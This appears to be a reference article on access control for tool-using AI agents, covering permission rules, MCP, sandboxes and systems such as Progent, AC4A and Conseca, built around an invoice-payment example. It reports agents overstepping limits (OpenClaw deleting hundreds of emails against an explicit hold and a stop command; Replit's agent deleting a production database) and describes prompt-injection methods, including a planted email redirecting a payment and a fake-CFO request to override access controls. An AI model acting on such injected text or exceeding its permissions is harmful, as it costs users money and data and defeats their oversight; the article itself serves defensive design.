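# Access control for AI agents: permissions for tools, shared memory and human approval

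## Agents, authority and the basic terms of access control

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out steps by calling tools. It can search a mailbox, edit a file, run code or send money, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text. Access control for agents is the set of rules and software that determine which steps may take effect, on whose authority, and when a person has to agree first. It draws on half a century of computer security, most of it developed for human users and fixed programs. An agent fits neither category well, because it acts with rights lent by a person or a firm but works out its own steps as it goes.

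The number of tools available to agents has grown quickly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a narrative review of 89 sources, cites a count of 177,436 tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026, a rising share of which act on the world instead of only reading from it. The count covers public code for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which agents discover and call tools. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the standard's developer kits, four times the level at the start of the year, though downloads are a loose measure of use.

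### An invoice for 4,200 euros

Alice works for a firm that gives its staff an AI assistant. She asks it to pay a supplier's invoice of 4,200 euros. The assistant has three tools: one reads her email, one searches a memory it shares with the firm's other agents, and one makes payments. It opens the supplier's email thread to find the invoice. A later message in the thread says the supplier's bank account has changed and gives a new number.

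Alice named the supplier and the sum but not the account to pay, leaving that choice to the assistant. The message may be genuine, since suppliers do change banks, or it may come from someone who has broken into the supplier's mailbox. The payment tool will accept either account number.

### The path of a tool call

A language model only produces output, so to give it tools, a developer wraps it in ordinary software, called the host, which carries out the actions. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes five steps. The host sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. The model returns a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in the arguments. The host runs its own code with those arguments. It then sends the output back to the model, along with everything that came before. The model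 either answers the user or returns another call, and this cycle can repeat many times within one task. Microsoft's *Use the functions tool* describes the same division, in which the model returns the call and the developer's code runs the function.

For the invoice, the loop runs at least twice. The model returns a call to search the mailbox, and the host runs the search and returns the thread. The model may then search the shared memory for the supplier. Finally, it returns a call to the payment tool with two arguments, an amount and an account number. The model copies the account number from whatever text is in its context.

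MCP standardises the traffic between the host and outside services. In Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host creates one client for each connection, and each client talks to exactly one server, a program that offers tools. Alice's assistant would have one server for mail and another for payments. The client fetches the server's list of tools, sends it the call the model has chosen, and returns the result. The host enforces security policy, handles the user's authorisation decisions and keeps the full conversation. Each server receives only the context it needs and cannot access the others.

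This arrangement keeps Alice's mail away from the payment server. But the server receives only a sum and an account number, so it cannot determine whether the number came from Alice, the firm's records or a stranger's email. Only the host has the request, the email and the proposed payment together.

Credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and tokens that a program presents to prove its identity or its rights, take a different route from the text. One possible arrangement for the invoice looks like this:

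| Step | What passes | Credential in use |
|---|---|---|
| Alice to the host | Her request | Alice's login, which the host checks |
| Host to the model | The request, the tool list, earlier results | The host's own key for the model service; nothing for the bank |
| Model to the host | A tool call: the tool's name, the amount, the account number | None |
| Host, through a client, to the payment server | The tool call | A token that the host attaches |
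| Payment server to the bank | A payment order | The firm's bank key, which the server holds |

The model never needs a credential, and a well-designed host does not expose keys to it. (An agent that can run commands on a computer may still find a key left in a file there.) Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the standard that governs tool calls, attaches credentials to each request rather than to a connection, so a server can show a caller only the tools that its credential permits. In the last row, the bank receives the firm's key and nothing that identifies Alice. Possessing such a key is enough to use it, as Surapani and colleagues point out, and the service that receives it cannot distinguish the intended agent from a hijacked one.

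### Principal, authentication, authorisation, access control

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defined a principal as the entity in a computer system that receives authorisations and is therefore the unit of accountability. For agents, a principal is a person, organisation or program whose authority an action can be based on and traced to. Surapani and colleagues arrange principals in five layers: the human user, the operator that deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the tools. Authority should decrease as it passes down these layers.

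The principal behind an action can easily be different from the program that performs it. If the bank's log records only that the firm's payment server sent 4,200 euros, it identifies the program but not Alice, on whose authority the server acted.

Authentication verifies which principal is making a request, and authorisation decides whether that principal may perform the requested action. Suppose Alice's firm lets only finance staff pay suppliers, and Bob, from marketing, signs in to the firm's AI assistant with his own password and asks it to pay an invoice. The system correctly authenticates him as Bob, but it should refuse to authorise the payment because he doesn't work in finance.

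Access control is the set of mechanisms that express and enforce such authorisation decisions. If the finance-only rule is written in the staff handbook, but the payment server checks only that a call carries the assistant's valid token, Bob's payment goes through even though the firm never authorised it.

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 glossary defined a permission as a particular form of access, such as reading a file as opposed to writing it. For agents, it is useful to define a permission as a stated decision that a given principal may perform a kind of action on a resource, may not perform it, or may perform it only after asking. The set of permissions that applies to an agent is its policy, and the software that checks an action against the policy before the action takes effect is an enforcement point. The 1975 glossary included a precursor to the requirement to ask first, called a "prescript".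 This was a rule that a user must follow before gaining access, which gives a person a chance to judge whether the access is needed.

### Principles and rules from older systems

Two design principles from the same tutorial recur in the literature on agents. Least privilege means that a program should hold only the rights its present task needs. Alice's assistant could read one email thread and pay one bill, for example, but would have no right to delete her mail. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access at the moment of use, even if the program passed a check when it started. If the assistant made forty payments in a day, the system would check the last one the same way as the first.

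An access control list is the simplest way to record who may do what. For each object, it names the principals that may use it. Lists of individual names soon become hard to maintain, so organisations write more general rules. Role-based rules attach permissions to a job, so any accounts clerk may pay suppliers. Attribute-based rules test properties of the person, the object, the action and the circumstances, so a clerk may pay up to 5,000 euros during office hours. Relationship-based rules follow links such as ownership or membership, and would let Alice pay the invoices of a project she belongs to.

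A program can pass checks of this kind and still do harm. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an example from the computer company Tymshare that Hardy called nearly true. A compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

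The user had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and it used that right for him. A program is called a confused deputy when someone who lacks certain rights leads it to use its own rights on their behalf.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds fault with each. The compiler could refuse file names in its own directory, but some users had legitimate reasons to use that directory. It could refuse the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to revise the check whenever a new one appeared. The engineers added a command that let a program choose, for each request, between its own authority and the user's, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources and having no way to keep them apart.

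Hardy's remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder describe as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to the object named on it. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for the output file. He can give only capabilities he already has, so he can't direct the output to the billing file. A capability combines the name of an object with the right to use it, whereas with an access list one party can supply the name and another the right.

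Current agent software still uses both approaches. A server that keeps a shopping basket between calls, for example, can give the agent an identifier for it, called a handle. Where the server authenticates its callers, according to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), "a handle is a name, not a capability", and the server should check the caller's rights on every call. Where the server authenticates nobody, the handle itself grants access to whoever holds it, so it should be hard to guess and should expire. (MCP documents also use "capability" in an unrelated sense, for a feature that a client or server supports.) Hardy's confused deputy problem also remains, and MCP's *Security best practices* lists it among the attacks on MCP implementations.

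### Why agents strain these ideas

Least privilege assumes that someone can specify in advance what access a program needs. This is roughly true of phone apps. A developer builds an app for a fixed purpose and selects its permissions, and an analyst can read the code to check whether the app needs them. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent has no such fixed program to check, because the user states the task in a sentence and the agent works out the steps as it runs. For example, a user might tell a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service where programmers track their code and its faults. The right policy would let the agent open that issue, write in its comment box and do nothing else, but nobody could have written that policy before the user made the request. If the user then asks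 for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different rights, and by now its working text contains material written by strangers. Clearing that text before drawing up a new policy is safe, but the agent loses what it has learned.

Complete mediation is difficult when the individual actions being checked have no clear meaning. A limit on payments can be checked at a payment tool that takes an amount and a recipient. If the agent instead operates the bank's website with a mouse and keyboard, that limit is hard to express as a rule about clicks and keystrokes.

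The deepest trouble comes from the way a model takes in text. Alice's request, the tool descriptions, the entries from shared memory and the bodies of emails all reach it through the same channel. Conventional computers can hold code and data apart: the processor can mark a region of memory so that nothing stored there will ever run as a program. A language model has no equivalent mark that reliably stops it from acting on a sentence in an email. Prompt injection exploits this. It is text in data an agent reads that the model treats as an instruction. (Many writers call this form "indirect", to distinguish it from hostile text that the user types in directly.)

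Banning an agent from following any instructions found in data would severely limit it, because it learns how to use a tool from the tool's description, which comes from outside. Similarly, if a GitLab issue includes a note that it depends on another issue, a good summary would cover both. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish an injection from a useful adjustment of the task by where the text came from and how much it changes the task. It may be impossible to determine either from the wording alone.

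Developers can train models to resist injected instructions, but training only lowers the probability of a violation, without the guarantee that the older mechanisms gave. Christodorescu and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a checker that correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests, where an attacker can search for inputs that fall in the remaining 1%. They doubt that anyone can build provable defences on such a base, and want systems to draw on reliable information from outside the model. Surapani and colleagues start from access control and reach a similar position, treating the model's output as an input to the authorisation decision and never as the decision itself. Both works argue persuasively for a check outside the model, but that does not settle what the check should examine.

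The invoice shows why that is hard. Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection as a kind of confused deputy, and the invoice case closely resembles Hardy's compiler. The writer of the email supplies the account number, as the Tymshare user supplied the file name, and the assistant supplies the right to pay. The payment passes the usual checks because Alice is who she claims to be, her job allows her to pay suppliers, and the amount is correct. A capability that allowed only one payment of 4,200 euros to the account already on file would stop the diversion. It would also block an honest change of account until someone in charge of the supplier records issued a new capability.

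The email can redirect the payment without containing a command. If it states that the supplier's account has changed and the assistant accepts this as fact, the assistant will send the money to the new account, and a filter that looks for commands will not catch the email. Checking the supplier's details in the shared memory may not help either, because another agent may have already read a similar message and saved the new account number there.

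## Permission rules for tool calls and where they are enforced

A check outside the model needs permission rules, each with five parts. The subject is the principal or agent the rule covers. The tool is the operation it governs, such as making a payment. The arguments are the values the model fills in, such as the payment amount and account number. Conditions are facts outside the call, such as the time of day or the sum the agent has already spent. The outcome is allow, deny or ask a person first. A policy also needs a default outcome for calls that match no rule.

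Alice's firm could write this policy for its payment tool, with the first matching rule deciding:

1. Deny any payment above 5,000 euros.
2. Allow Alice's assistant to pay a supplier during office hours, if the account number matches the finance department's supplier register.
3. Ask a member of the finance staff about a payment to any other account.
4. Deny everything else.

The host applies the policy after the model returns a call and before the payment server receives it. Three calls, all made during office hours, would fare as follows:

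| Call | Deciding rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4,200 euros to the account in the register | 2 | The payment goes through |
| 4,200 euros to the account in the email | 3 | The call waits for the finance staff |
| 42,000 euros to the account in the register | 1 | The host refuses the call |

The host only compares two numbers, so it does not have to work out whether the email is genuine. The comparison is useful because the firm's agents can write to the shared memory but not to the register.

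The firm can still pay twice under this policy, because rule 2 allows the model to repeat the first call an hour later. To prevent this, the call must include the invoice number as an argument, and the policy must check that no earlier payment has the same number.

### From the tool list to the data returned

A rule can take effect at several levels. The host can leave the payment tool off the list it sends to the model. It can list the tool but refuse calls to it in some conversations, or accept calls only with certain arguments. It can also limit what a call returns, so that a mailbox search returns only the supplier's thread. Limiting results matters because whatever the model reads can influence its later calls, and the agent can pass it on to others. This level is easy to neglect because reading looks harmless.

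The finer levels take more work to specify. Hiding a tool requires only its name, while filtering its results requires knowing how the underlying data is organised.

### An instruction to the model is not an enforced rule

The easiest way to restrict an agent is to write the restriction into the model's instructions. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tested how well this works, using 200 handwritten tasks and a registry of 507 tools from services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack. Each task gave the agent one role, such as analytics, and pushed it towards a tool from another field, such as payments. Some tasks named the forbidden operation and others only implied it. Some claimed special authority, and some began with a harmless request. In one task, a person claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund 5,000 dollars.

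Three models did the tasks under three conditions. In the first, the model received the tools of both fields (between 71 and 182 tools) with no guidance. In the second, its instructions also listed the permitted tools by name and forbade the rest. In the third, a proxy, a program between the agent and the tools, removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model received it. The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool.

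| Model | No guidance | Explicit allowlist | Filtered list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

For the first column, nobody had told the models which tools were off limits, so its figures do not measure disobedience. (The paper's abstract gives this range for models under explicit instruction, which does not match the conditions it goes on to describe.) The second column shows how well the models followed an instruction. Compliance varied widely, and no model avoided forbidden tools entirely. The zeros in the last column follow from the design, because a model cannot pick a tool that is not on its list. The proxy checks every call a second time before passing it on, in case a model produces a forbidden name anyway, for example because of an injected instruction.

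The percentages should be read with some caution because two of the models are small and old, and all three had to choose some tool on every task. In a separate run, Uppala let the models decline and gave them 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. With the allowlist in its instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no tool call in 99% of these cases, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. Forcing a choice may therefore account for much of Haiku's 11.5%. Newer models may well comply more often, but an operator would still have to measure the rate for each one.

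Filtering the tool list raised Llama's success on legitimate tasks from 73.6% to 82.1% but lowered Qwen's from 59.3% to 48.6%. The proxy refused none of the permitted calls, so the differences come from how each model chose among the tools it saw.

An instruction can also fail without an adversary. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, connected her inbox to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that manages email and calendars. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to". According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, the same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. On her real inbox, the agent deleted or archived hundreds of messages. Yue told it from her phone to stop, but it kept going, and she had to run to the computer to end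 its processes. In Ahmed (2026), *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, she admits to a "rookie mistake".

Yue says the large inbox triggered compaction, in which agent software condenses earlier material to make room in the model's context, and that her instruction was lost in the process. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* gives the same account and notes that the instruction was only a message in the chat. The agent later claimed to remember the rule and to have violated it, but this is poor evidence about the cause because Yue had just restated the rule in her question.

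The agent then saved the rule in a memory file that survives compaction, but the model may still not follow it. A credential that allowed reading but not deleting would have protected the messages whatever happened to the conversation. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, also concludes that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily enforced.

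### Progent: rules over calls and arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a rule system that checks each tool call with ordinary software. Each rule either allows or forbids calls to one tool when their arguments meet stated conditions. These can compare numbers, test whether a value is on a list, or match text against a pattern. Each rule also has a fallback for blocked calls, which can end the run, ask the user, or return an error message so that the agent tries something else. Progent has no separate "ask" outcome, so a firm that wants one writes a forbid rule whose fallback consults a person.

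When the model returns a call, the software selects the rules for that tool and puts the forbid rules first. It checks the call's arguments against each rule's conditions in order and applies the first rule whose conditions hold. If none applies, it blocks the call. The same call under the same policy always gets the same decision, whatever text led the model to make it.

Fixed rules are hard to write for an agent that learns what its task requires as it goes, so Progent also lets a language model draft the policy from the user's request and propose changes during the run. Injected text could influence those proposals. To contain this, Progent compares the old and new policies by the calls they permit. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that policy P allows. A proposed policy P′ is a narrowing if

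A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

that is, if it allows nothing that P blocks. Any other change is an expansion. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can hold together, searches for a call that P′ allows and P does not. If no such call exists, the change takes effect automatically. If one does, the change needs approval. Shi and colleagues call the resulting property monotonic confinement, since the set of permitted calls can only shrink between approvals.

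Suppose the policy allows payment of the invoice only to the account in the register. After reading the email, the model proposes replacing that account with the new one. The new policy would still allow only one account, but it would permit a payment that the old policy blocked, so the solver classifies the change as an expansion.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while exposed to planted text meant to divert them. Attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without a defence and in 1.0% with Progent, and the agents maintained their performance on legitimate tasks. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. A simpler defence, which removed whole tools before the run, let more attacks succeed on AgentDojo and reduced performance on legitimate tasks. It could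 not restrict a tool's arguments, so it had to either block the tool or allow every use of it.

These results are limited evidence for monotonic confinement because the approver in the main tests accepted every expansion, to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% therefore reflects the quality of the rules that the model drafted. A policy drafted once from the request and never updated brought the rate on AgentDojo down to 2.5%. The rate reached zero when a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, but this reviewer was assumed to be security-conscious and to reject malicious recipients. The reviewer's workload looks manageable, at least on this benchmark, where only 6% of updates were expansions.

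*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people find hard to write, and that hostile tool results may lead the update mechanism to relax them. The solver check answers the second objection where somebody reviews the expansions. The first objection stands, because a policy that allows payments to any account will let the diverted payment through every time.

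Progent also does not prevent harm done through permitted calls. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because they considered such attacks outside the system's scope. Progent does not cover false or harmful text in the agent's answers, or agents that work by clicking on a screen.

### AC4A: rules over resources

Each Progent rule applies to one tool, so if the firm adds a second payment tool, or the assistant uses the bank's website, somebody has to write the restriction again. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to the resource instead, so one permission applies however the agent reaches it.

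In AC4A, each application describes its resources as a tree. A calendar, for example, might divide into years, months and days. A permission pairs an action with a place in the tree, so a permission to read June 2026 covers every day in that month. The application also supplies a function that translates each call into the permissions it requires. AC4A subtracts whatever the existing permissions cover from those requirements and allows the call only if nothing remains.

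For example, a request for events from mid-June to mid-July might require read permission for both months. If the user has granted read access only for June, AC4A blocks the call and shows the missing July permission, which the user can add if the request was legitimate. Adding an event in June would also fail, because permission to read does not include permission to create.

For agents that use a browser, AC4A covers the unauthorised parts of a web page before the agent sees it. A configuration file links parts of the page to resources and actions. In a demonstration on the travel site Expedia, an agent with permission to read flight data could see the flights but not a car-rental pop-up. The same method can limit an agent to viewing the last five transactions on a credit card.

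Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A on a tic-tac-toe game and a flight booking, so there are no attack rates to compare with Progent's. AC4A's security depends on an accurate description of what each application's calls access. If a calendar's description lists only January for a call that also reads half of February, AC4A enforces the wrong limit. On web pages, AC4A leaves visible any element that the configuration file omits, whereas Progent blocks anything its rules omit. People other than a site's developers can write these files, as Sharma and Grossman did for Outlook's calendar, but a redesign of the page can break them.

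The invoice policy would fit AC4A only in part. The supplier's account can be a resource and "pay" an action on it, but the 5,000-euro limit does not fit because permissions cannot yet compare amounts. Sharma and Grossman describe a similar case, a checkout capped at 200 dollars, which they would have to model as a separate resource from checkout in general. Permissions also last until someone removes them, so write access granted to move one meeting would later let the agent delete another meeting on the same day.

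### Manifests and sandboxes

Progent and AC4A examine the call, or the page, that passes between agent and tool. Neither controls what the tool's program does after it receives an approved call. Many MCP servers run on the user's computer with all the user's rights, so an MCP server for email could answer a search correctly and also send private files to a stranger.

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a server that appears to look up places on Google Maps. Its description is harmless, but its code replaces Google's address with an attacker's. A rule about the tool call would not block this, because the call is an ordinary request for a place.

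AgentBound adapts Android's permission model, in which each app declares the access it needs. Every MCP server gets a manifest, a file listing the kinds of resources it may use, such as files, network connections and secrets. An enforcement engine, AgentBox, runs the server and blocks access to anything not listed. The server's code needs no changes. If the map server's manifest permitted connections only to Google's address, AgentBox would block the connection to the attacker's address.

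Bühler and colleagues automated the writing of manifests by generating them from source code. They collected the 296 most popular MCP servers and sent 96 generated manifests to the servers' developers for review. The developers who replied judged 80.9% of them correct. The generated manifests are therefore useful first drafts, but an error in one can break the server or grant it too much access. In tests with several malicious servers, AgentBound blocked most of the attacks and added an average delay of 0.6 milliseconds.

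This kind of containment is a form of sandbox, a restricted environment in which the operating system limits what a program can read, change or connect to. A program must go through the operating system to open a file or a network connection, so the limits hold however its code is written. They normally also apply to any programs it starts. Yan notes that OpenAI's coding agent Codex combines a sandbox with approval settings and fixed rules. Anthropic's Claude Code also supports a sandbox. Sharma and Grossman describe IsolateGPT, a design that runs each tool in its own sandbox and routes exchanges between tools through a central planner.

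Sandboxes are most useful where an agent can run arbitrary commands, because rules about the text of a command are easy to get wrong. Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* documents the rules for Azure SRE Agent, which runs and repairs cloud services. An administrator can deny shell commands that match a pattern for deletion, but this rule doesn't cover the tool that runs Python scripts, which needs its own rule. A sandbox without write access to a folder protects that folder from both shell commands and Python scripts.

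But a sandbox cannot check whether a payment matches a supplier or an invoice. The payment server has to connect to the bank, and because that connection is encrypted, the operating system cannot distinguish a payment to one account from a payment to another. Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that AgentBound, too, cannot prevent misuse of access that the manifest grants. The firm would therefore need both a sandbox around the payment server and a rule that checks the account number.

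### When two rules match the same call

Suppose the firm requires approval for every payment, but Alice has set her own conversation to allow the payment tool without approval. Both rules match the 4,200-euro payment, so whether it needs approval depends on which rule takes precedence.

In Azure SRE Agent, administrators set global rules, which can allow a tool call, deny it or require a person's approval ("ask"). Rules for one customised agent or one conversation can only allow calls. The software checks for a deny rule first, then an allow rule, then an ask rule, so Alice's rule would prevail and the payment would run at once. Microsoft intends this to let users skip approval for tools they have already checked. In the proxy Yan built, the most restrictive matching rule wins, so the payment would wait for a person.

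Azure SRE Agent also does not always enforce "ask" and "deny" rules. An ask rule pauses the agent only in Review mode. In Autonomous mode, the software approves the call automatically. Hooks, which are custom scripts or language-model judges that evaluate a call in context, take precedence over all the rules. If a user-defined hook returns "allow", the call runs even if a global rule denies it. Only administrators can create hooks, and the system logs every override, but an administrator who adds a deny rule still cannot be sure that it holds without reading the hooks.

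A rule like the invoice one would need a hook to check the account number, because Azure's ordinary rules can match arguments only for tools that run commands. If that hook returned "allow" for every account in the register, payments to those accounts would continue even after an administrator had denied all payments in an emergency. A safer hook would refuse accounts that aren't in the register and return no decision on the others, so that the remaining rules still applied to them.

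In Progent, an organisation, a developer and a user can each set a layer of policy, and the layers have a fixed order of priority. The software checks the highest layer first and moves to the next only if no rule matches the call, so a lower layer cannot allow a call that a higher one forbids. Shi and colleagues state a stronger guarantee, that the combined policy allows only what the top layer allows, but their algorithm does not ensure this, because a lower layer can allow a call that no rule in the top layer covers. An organisation that wants to block a payment therefore has to forbid it explicitly.

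The systems also differ in how they handle calls that match no rule. Progent blocks them, Yan's proxy prompts the user, and Azure SRE Agent runs them unless the tool has its own approval requirement. This default determines what happens if a firm adds a payment tool and forgets to write a rule for it.

### Who writes the rules, and what turns them into checks

Most of the design choices so far concern enforcement, but someone also has to set the policy. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 systems, published or proposed between 2024 and 2026, that let individual users have their own permissions. A single rule for all users might, for instance, allow an agent to send passport details only to recognised airlines. That would be too strict for a customer of a small travel agency and too loose for someone who never wants the details shared.

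Their taxonomy covers how someone specifies a policy, how the system derives its internal rules from that policy, and how it enforces those rules. For each of these three stages, the table lists the approaches from least to most user control.

| Stage | Approaches |
|---|---|
| Specification | None; ordinary language; security labels such as high and low; a choice of fixed options; structured rules; arbitrary code |
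| Derivation | No user input; a model predicts the policy from the request or context; a model translates the user's stated policy; ordinary software translates it; the user's policy applies exactly as written |
| Enforcement | None beyond the agent's own compliance; a third party's mechanism; a model judges compliance; a model writes checking code for each request; a model writes it once from the policy; ordinary software checks; the user judges each action |

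Of the 21 systems, twelve try to keep the user's effort low, eleven base their policies on a formal specification, and twelve enforce their policies deterministically. Michael and Roesner conclude that no system fully achieves all three aims. The aims conflict. Most people can write "never pay anyone new", but that rule doesn't specify whether a known supplier with a changed account counts as new. A model can decide, but it may decide differently the next time. A formal rule gives the same answer each time, but someone has to learn the notation to write it.

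The survey classes Progent as formal and deterministic, but not as low-effort. The effort rating may not hold for the current version, in which a model drafts the rules and the user reviews only changes that expand permissions. AC4A lets users write permissions in ordinary language, but Michael and Roesner do not class its enforcement as deterministic, because the functions that applications supply could call a model. Sharma and Grossman's published examples are plain code, so whether enforcement is deterministic depends on the application.

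The survey lists one system, FORGE, under all three aims, so its conclusion depends on the word "fully", and the gap may be narrower than the main finding suggests. A clearer gap is that none of the 21 systems comes with a proof that its enforcement code correctly applies the policy it receives.

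## Fitting permissions to a single task

The payment rules for Alice's firm cover every invoice her assistant might handle, but today she has asked it to pay only one. The rules would also let it pay thirty other registered suppliers, and a mistake or an injected instruction could make it do so.

A task scope is the set of actions and resources that one request requires, whereas a role covers everything an agent may ever do. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, recommend using both. In their example, an agent first calculates a total and then emails the result. The agent's role may include both the calculator and the email tool, but during the first step it should have only the calculator, so that no text it reads then can make it send an email.

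Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* reports that companies typically give an agent a fixed set of credentials at set-up, covering every tool its role might need for any task. Noyan proposes limiting the agent to its role's permissions, using a classifier to narrow them further for each task, and prohibiting certain combinations. *Task-Based Authorization*, documentation for the permission system OpenFGA, describes agents that start with no permissions and gain access to specific actions only when necessary.

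An agent can do damage when its role gives it more access than its task needs. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database, which held live data. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) traces the deletion to a sandbox configuration that gave the agent write access to production resources during a development task.

### A scope for the invoice

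Alice's request names a supplier and a sum. A reasonable first scope would let the assistant read the supplier's emails, look up the supplier in the shared memory and make one payment of 4,200 euros. Each of these rights could be too narrow, too wide or both.

| Right | Too narrow if | What it allows beyond the task |
|---|---|---|
| Read emails from the supplier | The invoice came from the supplier's bookkeeper | Reading old correspondence about other matters |
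| Look up the supplier in shared memory | The entry is under a parent company's name | Reading notes that have nothing to do with the invoice |
| Pay 4,200 euros once, to the account in the supplier register | The supplier really has changed banks | Nothing, if the register is correct |
| Pay 4,200 euros once, to any account | The invoice is for a different sum | Paying a thief |

The last two rows are alternatives, and Alice's words fit both. The agent can use the register to choose between them only if someone at the firm has already decided that payments must follow it.

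### Steps that emerge during the work

Least privilege is hard to apply because an agent discovers many of its steps while working. Let r be the request and d the data the agent reads while carrying it out. Assume there is only one right way to do the task, and let N(r, d) be the set of calls the task requires. A scope S is too narrow if it lacks a call in N(r, d), and too wide if it contains a call outside N(r, d).

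A system that fixes the scope before the agent reads anything can use only r. Suppose the data could turn out to be either d₁ or d₂, and these require different calls. For the task to succeed in both cases, the scope must satisfy

S ⊇ N(r, d₁) ∪ N(r, d₂),

which makes it too wide in at least one of them. For the invoice, d₁ could be a mailbox in which the supplier has kept its bank and d₂ one in which it has moved. Nobody at the firm knows the new account number until the email arrives, so a scope that covers both cases has to allow any account. The system could instead let the scope depend on d, but then anyone who can write part of d can influence the scope.

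Wang and colleagues conclude that permissions fixed in advance cannot be a complete solution, because new sub-goals appear during a task and outside conditions change.

Some agents plan every step before they read outside data. Del Rosario and colleagues favour this design because injected text then can't add a step to the plan. Injected text can still change the values that pass from one step to the next, such as an account number. The design is also rigid. If the plan turns out to be wrong, the agent has to revise it after reading outside data, which exposes the new plan to injected text.

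An agent's own restraint is a poor substitute for a scope. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites tests of 11 agents in 544 scenarios where a tool with fewer privileges would have been enough. Six agents chose a more powerful tool in over 30% of cases.

### Conseca: a policy written from the request

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents Conseca, which has a language model write a new policy for each request. The model receives the request, the tool documentation, some example policies and any context the developer has marked as trusted. In the prototype, trusted context includes email addresses, file names and the date, but not the contents of emails or files. For each operation, the policy specifies whether the agent may use it, what its arguments must look like, and why. Ordinary software then checks every call against the policy.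 If the policy does not allow a call, the software blocks it and returns the reason so that the agent can try something else.

In one example, Alice asks an agent to fetch her unread work emails and respond to any that are urgent. The resulting policy forbids deletion and allows emails from Alice only to addresses at her workplace, with "urgent" in the subject line. This blocks a reply to a stranger, and also a reply to a colleague whose message is headed "Server down", unless the agent adds "urgent" to the subject.

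Tsai and Bagdasarian tested the prototype on 20 office tasks, running each five times. They also planted an email telling the reader to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to another address.

| Policy | Average tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Allow everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Forbid all changes | 0 | Yes |
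| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

With Conseca, the agent completed about two fewer tasks out of 20. Conseca sometimes refused harmless steps that a task did not strictly require, such as creating an empty file before writing a summary into it, and the agent, which was rather basic, then got stuck. The security result is more tentative because it rests mainly on one planted email and includes no attack success rate.

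Conseca can protect the invoice payment if the developer includes the supplier register in the trusted context, because the model can then write the registered account number into the policy. Otherwise the model has to leave the account open or forbid the payment. Trusting more context makes policies more precise but gives attackers more places to hide instructions. Tsai and Bagdasarian note that even an email address could contain some. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) uses the same order for coding agents, setting the maximum permissions for the whole task before any text from the code repository is available.

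A model that writes rules can also leave some out. Wang and colleagues report that generated rules for AgentSpec, a system that enforces rules on agents as they run, had a recall of 70.96%, which they interpret as missing nearly 30% of the necessary constraints. In Conseca, a missing permission would block a legitimate action rather than let a dangerous one through. AgentSpec's rules are general safety constraints, so the figure only roughly indicates how well a model would choose permissions for one request. Recall also doesn't measure how many of the generated rules were wrong or unnecessary.

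### MiniScope: the smallest sufficient set of rights

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) replaces the model's judgement with a calculation. It starts from OAuth, a standard that lets an application use someone's account without the password. The application receives a token that carries one or more scopes, which are permission bundles defined by the service. Each scope covers a fixed set of operations, such as reading mail, and a task may need several scopes.

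The agent first submits a plan listing the operations it intends to call. MiniScope then looks for the cheapest set of OAuth scopes that covers the plan. Let xᵥ be 1 if the set includes scope v and 0 if it does not. The solver minimises

Σᵥ cost(v) · xᵥ

on the condition that at least one chosen scope covers each planned operation. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it allows. Because every x is a whole number, this is an integer program, a standard type of optimisation problem.

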